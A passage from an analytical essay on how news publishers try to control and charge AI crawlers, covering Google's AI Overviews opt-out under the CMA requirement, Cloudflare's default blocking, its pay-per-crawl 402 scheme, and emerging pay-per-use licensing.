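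Google had until December 3, 2026, to meet most of the British requirement, and three more months to add a control over individual pages (CMA, *The publisher conduct requirement*). As of December 5, it was unclear whether Google had met the first deadline. The grounding switch was in place well before the deadline, but the click data and the extension of Google-Extended to fine-tuning are harder for outsiders to confirm. Google's first compliance report is due by January 3, 2027. DCN does not appear to have commented publicly on the requirement or the switch.

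### A switch or a separate crawler

The switch comes close to the opt-out that Kint asked for, but it does not separate the crawlers. Googlebot still copies the page, and the publisher has to trust Google not to use the copy for AI answers. If Google used a second crawler for AI, the publisher could block it at its own server and check its logs for attempted visits.

Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for many sites and sells them tools for blocking crawlers, wants regulators to require this separation. Palmieri and Hufnagel argue in *Google's AI advantage* that with an opt-out, Google sets the rules and decides what the control covers, while publishers have limited ways to check whether it respects their choice. They also argue that Google has an unfair advantage over other AI companies. Nearly seven times as many Cloudflare customers blocked crawlers such as GPTBot and ClaudeBot as blocked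 Googlebot and Microsoft's Bingbot. Over two months, Googlebot reached about 1.8 times as many different pages as GPTBot, and 167 times as many as the crawler of the AI search company Perplexity.

These figures show that publishers can't realistically block Googlebot. They are weaker evidence that Google has an advantage in AI, because the largest search engine would crawl more pages than its rivals even without AI products, and the figures don't measure how many of those pages Google uses for AI. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in the outcome, since its customers can block or charge an AI crawler only if it is separate from the search crawler.

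Google told the CMA that separation would be too onerous. By Cloudflare's account, the authority considered separation "equally effective" when it published its draft in January 2026, but chose controls over how Google uses content because of the burden on Google. It is reasonable to prefer the less burdensome remedy if the two really are equally effective. Palmieri and Hufnagel reply that Google already runs nearly 20 other crawlers. Google's warnings about the burden also deserve some scepticism, because one of its executives called even the opt-out a "huge engineering project" in February and Google began testing it less than four months later.

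Google separately opposed splitting Google-Extended into two tokens, arguing that this would delay the new controls and confuse publishers. That objection is about how precisely publishers can state their preferences, not whether Google should run a second crawler.

Separate crawlers would not by themselves keep publishers' content out of AI Overviews, which draw on the search index. Google could still answer questions from the copy its search crawler had fetched. Regulators would also have to forbid that reuse, and publishers would again depend on Google to obey. Separation would still give publishers a firm block against direct collection for AI, which a setting in Search Console cannot provide.

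### Why opting out may not help

Cohen and Davies think both sides of this argument are addressing the wrong problem. In April 2026, before the CMA's final decision, they argued that AI Overviews harm publishers mainly by keeping readers on Google, whichever publishers supply the text. If the magazine with the stain guide opts out, Google can write the same advice from a rival's page, and the magazine loses its link in the answer without getting its readers back. Google acknowledges on its help page that content from other sites "may appear similar to yours".

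Original reporting may not protect a publisher either. Cohen and Davies give the example of a subscription newspaper that opts out and then exposes a politician's wrongdoing after years of work. Competitors rewrite the story, and the AI Overview cites them instead. Each publisher therefore has a reason to stay in, even if all of them would be better off leaving together. Cohen and Davies conclude that regulators should at least make Google pay licence fees.

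They support the point with figures from the marketing agency Seer Interactive, which found that sites cited in an AI Overview had nearly three times the click-through rate of sites left out. This probably exaggerates how many clicks a publisher would lose by leaving, because Google tends to cite pages that would attract clicks anyway. They also wrongly claim that using Google-Extended means withdrawing from Google Search, which Google's documentation contradicts. Neither problem undermines the main argument, which depends only on Google being able to replace the content of publishers that leave. A stain guide will be easy to replace, but a columnist or a proprietary dataset will be harder, so a few of DCN's members may gain bargaining power from the switch while most do not. The first good test will come from the compliance reports, which must include data on how many publishers use each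 control.

### A "real opt-out" and the permission rule

In 2024 Pedigo insisted that no technical signal should create an "opt out" system. Ten months later Kint demanded a "real opt-out". These positions are compatible because DCN can hold that Google needs permission and also want a practical way to stop Google while courts and regulators decide whether permission is required. In demanding licensing, Kint still assumes that Google should ask and pay.

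The opt-out could weaken the permission rule. American courts have sometimes inferred consent when an owner knew how to refuse and chose not to, and Google now offers every site a well-publicised way to refuse and includes those that don't use it. DCN could have asked Google to leave sites out of AI answers until their owners agreed, but Kint's four demands did not include that. Before this control existed, a publisher could say it hadn't opted out because doing so would have hurt it in search. Its best explanation now is Cohen and Davies's argument that a publisher that opts out alone mostly gives its place to a competitor.

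## Blocking crawlers by default and charging them per crawl

Robots.txt, Google-Extended and Google's new switch work only if the company running the crawler does as the publisher asks. A publisher can also block crawlers directly. Its server, or a network company that handles traffic before it reaches the server, checks each request and sends unwanted crawlers an error code, usually 403 Forbidden, instead of the page. A crawler can simply ignore robots.txt, but to get past a block it has to disguise itself as another visitor.

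Large publishers can run these checks themselves, but many sites leave them to Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for about a fifth of the web.

### What "by default" meant in July 2025

On July 1, 2025, Cloudflare (2025) announced that it was the first internet infrastructure company to block AI crawlers "by default". But according to the same announcement, Cloudflare would ask the owner of each new domain at sign-up whether to allow AI crawlers, which is not really a default because the owner has to choose.

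Other accounts describe a stronger default. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear write in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that Cloudflare blocked training crawlers on new domains unless the owner chose otherwise. IBM's *Cloudflare wants to save the internet from the risks of “zero-click” content* quotes Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, as writing that the new default would block AI crawlers "unless they pay creators for their content". The accounts are consistent if the sign-up form had blocking preselected and let the owner change it.

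The change was narrower than the headline. It did not alter existing customers' settings. They had been able to block AI crawlers with one click since September 2024, and more than a million had done so. The block was also aimed at crawlers that only collect training data, as Cloudflare (2026) explained when it replaced the setting a year later, so it never applied to Googlebot.

The change did make a difference, though, for a new local news site with no technical staff. CJR's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Bots from Scraping Web Content Without Permission* (2025) notes that until then, AI crawlers could access a Cloudflare customer's site unless the customer blocked them.

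### What DCN endorsed

In a statement for Cloudflare's announcement, Kint said that "permission is the law when it comes to copyrighted content" and that Cloudflare's technology would help ensure that AI companies couldn't sidestep the rules. His first claim treats a fair use question as settled when American courts are still deciding it. The second is easier to defend, because fair use can excuse a company for copying an article but doesn't oblige the publisher to supply it, so publishers can block crawlers whatever the courts decide.

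The change met some of DCN's demands. The owner of a new site could now refuse crawlers, at least those used for training, without having to say so or learn each crawler's name. Cloudflare also gave AI companies a way to declare whether a crawler was for training, inference (which includes grounding) or search, a voluntary version of the disclosure that Pedigo had asked for. But blocking crawlers can't remove copies that AI companies already hold, and the change didn't separate search from AI at Google.

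Kint endorsed the blocking but didn't mention pay per crawl, the system for charging crawlers that Cloudflare launched the same day. Quora's head of product praised that system by name in the same press release. Kint called Cloudflare's move a step towards a "fair value exchange", which suggests that he would welcome payment in some form. Any position DCN has since taken on pay per crawl is hard to find. One can't assume that DCN supports it, because DCN wants publishers to authorize particular uses of their work, while pay per crawl charges for page requests.

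### How pay per crawl works

Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) describes the original design. The publisher sets one price per request for its whole site, then decides for each crawler whether to admit it free, charge it or block it.

The crawler first has to prove its identity, since otherwise anyone could run up a bill in another company's name. Its operator generates a pair of linked cryptographic keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. The operator registers with Cloudflare, and the crawler signs every request with the secret key. Cloudflare then checks the signature against the public key. This is more reliable than checking the user agent, which anyone can copy, because producing a valid signature requires the secret key.

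When the crawler requests a page that carries a charge, Cloudflare answers with status code 402, a little-used part of the web's basic protocol, and states the price:

```
HTTP 402 Payment Required
crawler-price: USD 0.005
```

The crawler can leave, or it can repeat the request with a line that accepts the price. It can also state a maximum price in its first request, which avoids the need for a second. If the publisher's price is lower than the maximum, the operator pays only the publisher's price. Cloudflare then sends the page and records the charge. Later it adds up the charges, bills the crawler's operator and pays the publisher. A crawler whose operator has no billing account also receives the 402 but can't pay, so the charge effectively blocks it.

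In a hypothetical example, a regional newspaper charges half a cent per request. One crawler offers up to a cent per page and fetches 40,000 pages in a month, which earns the paper $200 before any fees. A second crawler requests 10,000 pages but offers at most a fifth of a cent for each, so it gets none of them and pays nothing.

If the articles collected by the first crawler included an investigation into the town's water supply, and the AI company used it to answer 20,000 questions, the paper would still earn only half a cent from that article. It would earn the same if the company used the article for training, because the price is charged per request, regardless of how the article is used. Cloudflare left separate licences for training, inference and search to a later stage.

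### Who has adopted it

Pay per crawl has been slow to move beyond testing, and Cloudflare was still inviting applications for the private beta in July 2026. Cloudflare's *Pay Per Crawl (Private beta)* (2025) describes features added in December 2025, including more flexible pricing and a directory that crawlers can use to find sites that charge. CJR names one AI company that takes part, the start-up ProRata, whose founder had already argued that AI companies should pay for what they crawl. Cloudflare does not seem to have published how much crawlers have paid.

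In Cloudflare's *The next step for content creators in working with AI bots* (2025), Allen, Kini and Whiteside reported that the company's customers were sending more than a billion 402 responses on an average day. A crawler receives a 402 when it has not paid. Cloudflare also lets paying customers outside the beta send the code with a message, such as an email address for licensing enquiries, so the number is a poor measure of sales.

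### Googlebot

Publishers rely too heavily on Google's search traffic to block Googlebot, and in 2026 Cloudflare found that it couldn't easily block it for them. In July it announced that from September 15, customers who blocked training would also block crawlers that combine training with search, naming Googlebot, Apple's Applebot and Microsoft's Bingbot. The plan would have pressed Google to run separate crawlers, which Cloudflare also wants regulators to require. But while Google decided whether to do so, publishers would have risked losing its search traffic, and Google supplies about 88 percent of referral traffic by Weiss and colleagues' figures.

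Cloudflare first softened its planned automatic block in August, when it offered a setting that let cooperating crawlers keep their access for search, according to PPC Land. It abandoned the automatic block on September 15, Rijo (2026) reports in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*. If a publisher picks the new setting, Disallow AI Training, Cloudflare still blocks the training crawlers of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI at the network level. Google's, Apple's and Microsoft's crawlers can still access the site for search, and Cloudflare adds a line to robots.txt asking them not to train on the pages. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) calls these three companies' crawlers "Accountable".

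For the company that worries DCN most, publishers are therefore back to making a request in robots.txt instead of blocking the crawler at the network level. Microsoft does not expect to honour the request until early 2027. The setting also covers only training, so a publisher still needs Google's own switch to stay out of AI Overviews.

Cloudflare offers a stricter setting that blocks all three crawlers, search included. Few publishers are likely to want it, since Rijo reports that 17 percent of Cloudflare's sites block AI training but less than 1 percent block search.

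Cloudflare's July plan would also set new sites to admit search crawlers by default but block training crawlers and agents (bots that fetch a page for a waiting user) on pages with advertising. FutureCIO (2026) reported that the same defaults would apply to existing free customers who had not changed their settings. This extends protection to many more publishers that have not stated a preference, and it covers some grounding. But pages without ads stay open, and Cloudflare classifies any crawler that stores pages to answer later questions about them as a search crawler. Unlike the IETF's draft definition of search, Cloudflare's does not exclude generated summaries. An AI company could therefore generate answers from a publisher's pages without the publisher's agreement, which DCN's 2023 principles were meant to prevent.

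Publishers who rely on these defaults depend on Cloudflare, which rewrote its rules twice in one summer and has nearly 80 percent of leading AI companies as customers. Washington Monthly (2026) argues that Cloudflare's controls could reduce the imbalance of power between journalists and big technology companies, but carry risks that government policy must address.

### Crawlers that hide their identity

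A signature identifies a crawler only if its operator chooses to sign its requests. Cloudflare blocks unverified bots by default, but it first has to recognise that a visitor is a bot, and each wrong guess may turn away a reader. AdMonsters' *Pay to Crawl* calls the network controls a big improvement on robots.txt but not foolproof. Cloudflare acknowledges that bot traffic increasingly blends in with human traffic.

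Charging could make this worse. If honest crawlers pay and disguised ones read for free, operators have a reason to disguise their crawlers wherever detection is weak. Cloudflare's main deterrent is that a dishonest bot can lose its verified status on more than 20 percent of web domains. That would hurt a large AI company, which has products to run and a reputation to protect, but it matters much less to a scraper that never had the status.

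The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act of July 2026, a bill the News/Media Alliance wrote, would address undisclosed crawlers through law. Its subject is close to the disclosure Pedigo demanded, whether or not DCN backs it. Such a law could give companies with assets in the United States a reason to be honest. It would do less about operators who are abroad or untraceable, and publishers would still need evidence of who had visited their sites.

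### Small publishers

Allen and colleagues imagine an AI bot copying three years of a regional news site's archive in minutes. The publisher is too small to get the AI company's attention, so it can either block the crawler and give up any hope of a deal or let it in for free. Pay per crawl lets such a publisher set a price without negotiating. This partly answers Sag's objection that licensing can't work across the whole web, but only for sites that use the system and own the rights to what they publish.

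Publishers can set a price more easily than they can get AI companies to pay it. CJR raises the question of whether The New York Times will be able to charge two or four times as much as a local newspaper. The gap could be wider. An AI company loses nothing by skipping a local paper's version of a national story. The paper may be the only one to cover the town's council meeting, but few of the company's users will ask about it. Cloudflare concedes that the bigger problem for many small sites is that nobody can find them, and a charge that sends AI search engines elsewhere won't help with that.

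These measures could also hurt readers. Shayne Longpre, a doctoral researcher at MIT quoted by CJR, warns that defences against crawlers are dividing the web into closed areas and making ordinary people face more logins and captchas. Publishers can exempt archives and researchers from charges, but each publisher has to remember to do so.

### Whether the fight over access is lost

Pete Pachal, a journalist who writes about AI and the media, argues that publishers have already lost the fight over access. Much of the evidence supports him. AI companies already have years of articles, other websites repost new ones, and Googlebot still crawls publishers' sites. If he is right, publishers should bargain over how AI companies use their work rather than spend money protecting it.

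The best reply is that news goes out of date. A model trained on last year's archive doesn't contain last night's council vote, so an AI company that wants to answer questions about the vote needs a new report of it. Publishers can therefore refuse access each time they publish an article. A block also makes it hard for an AI company to claim later that the publisher consented by staying silent. This reply works well for exclusive, current reporting, but it does little for a guide to removing wine stains, which will be as useful in five years as it is today.

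Weiss and colleagues say that blocking made content scarce, which gave publishers leverage and led to better deals. This is plausible, but they don't test it. Their count of more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies starts in 2023, two years before Cloudflare changed its default, and they don't compare publishers that blocked crawlers with publishers that didn't.

### Paying for use

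Cloudflare itself has begun to move away from charging for access. Under Pay Per Use, which it announced in July 2026, publishers earn money when their content appears in AI results or otherwise creates value, according to IT Brief New Zealand. The AI search companies Ceramic.ai and You.com are early partners. At an invented rate of a tenth of a cent per answer, the investigation into the town's water would earn $20 instead of half a cent.

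Cloudflare can count page requests on its own network, but it can't see how an AI company composes an answer, so payment for use presumably depends on that company's records. It is also unclear how the scheme would price training, where an answer can't be traced to a single article.

Google is running a similar experiment. The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews* reported that the company pays publishers according to how much their content contributes to its AI answers. Davies and Guaglione (2026), in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*, call this approach "pay-per-value". Slashdot's *Google Reportedly Tests Paying Publishers For AI Search Results* (2026) relays that one publisher earned more than $1 million over a year and another about $50,000 to $60,000. Southern (2026), in *Google AI Pilot Pays Some Sites Under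 0.1% Of Ad Revenue*, reports that for some sites the payments equal less than 0.1 percent of advertising revenue, and that some participants can't tell how Google calculates them. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely*, adds that publishers struggle to track their payments from month to month in Search Console.

Kint asked Google in 2025 to pay for licences, and with the pilot Google at least concedes that publishers' content has a price. But Google measures the content's contribution and decides what it is worth. A tenth of a percent of advertising revenue would also make up for very little of the search traffic that DCN's members have reported losing.

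Collective licensing would give publishers more bargaining power. Under such a scheme, many owners appoint one organisation to license their work on common terms and share out the proceeds, as songwriters do to license their songs to radio stations. Small publishers would not need to negotiate alone, and Google would find it harder to replace thousands of publishers at once than the single defector in Cohen and Davies's example. The organisation would still have to decide how much each member's work contributed, and American publishers that jointly withheld their content could face an antitrust suit. Weiss and colleagues report that collective schemes are growing, but they doubt that licensing as it works today will fully replace publishers' lost income from referrals and advertising.
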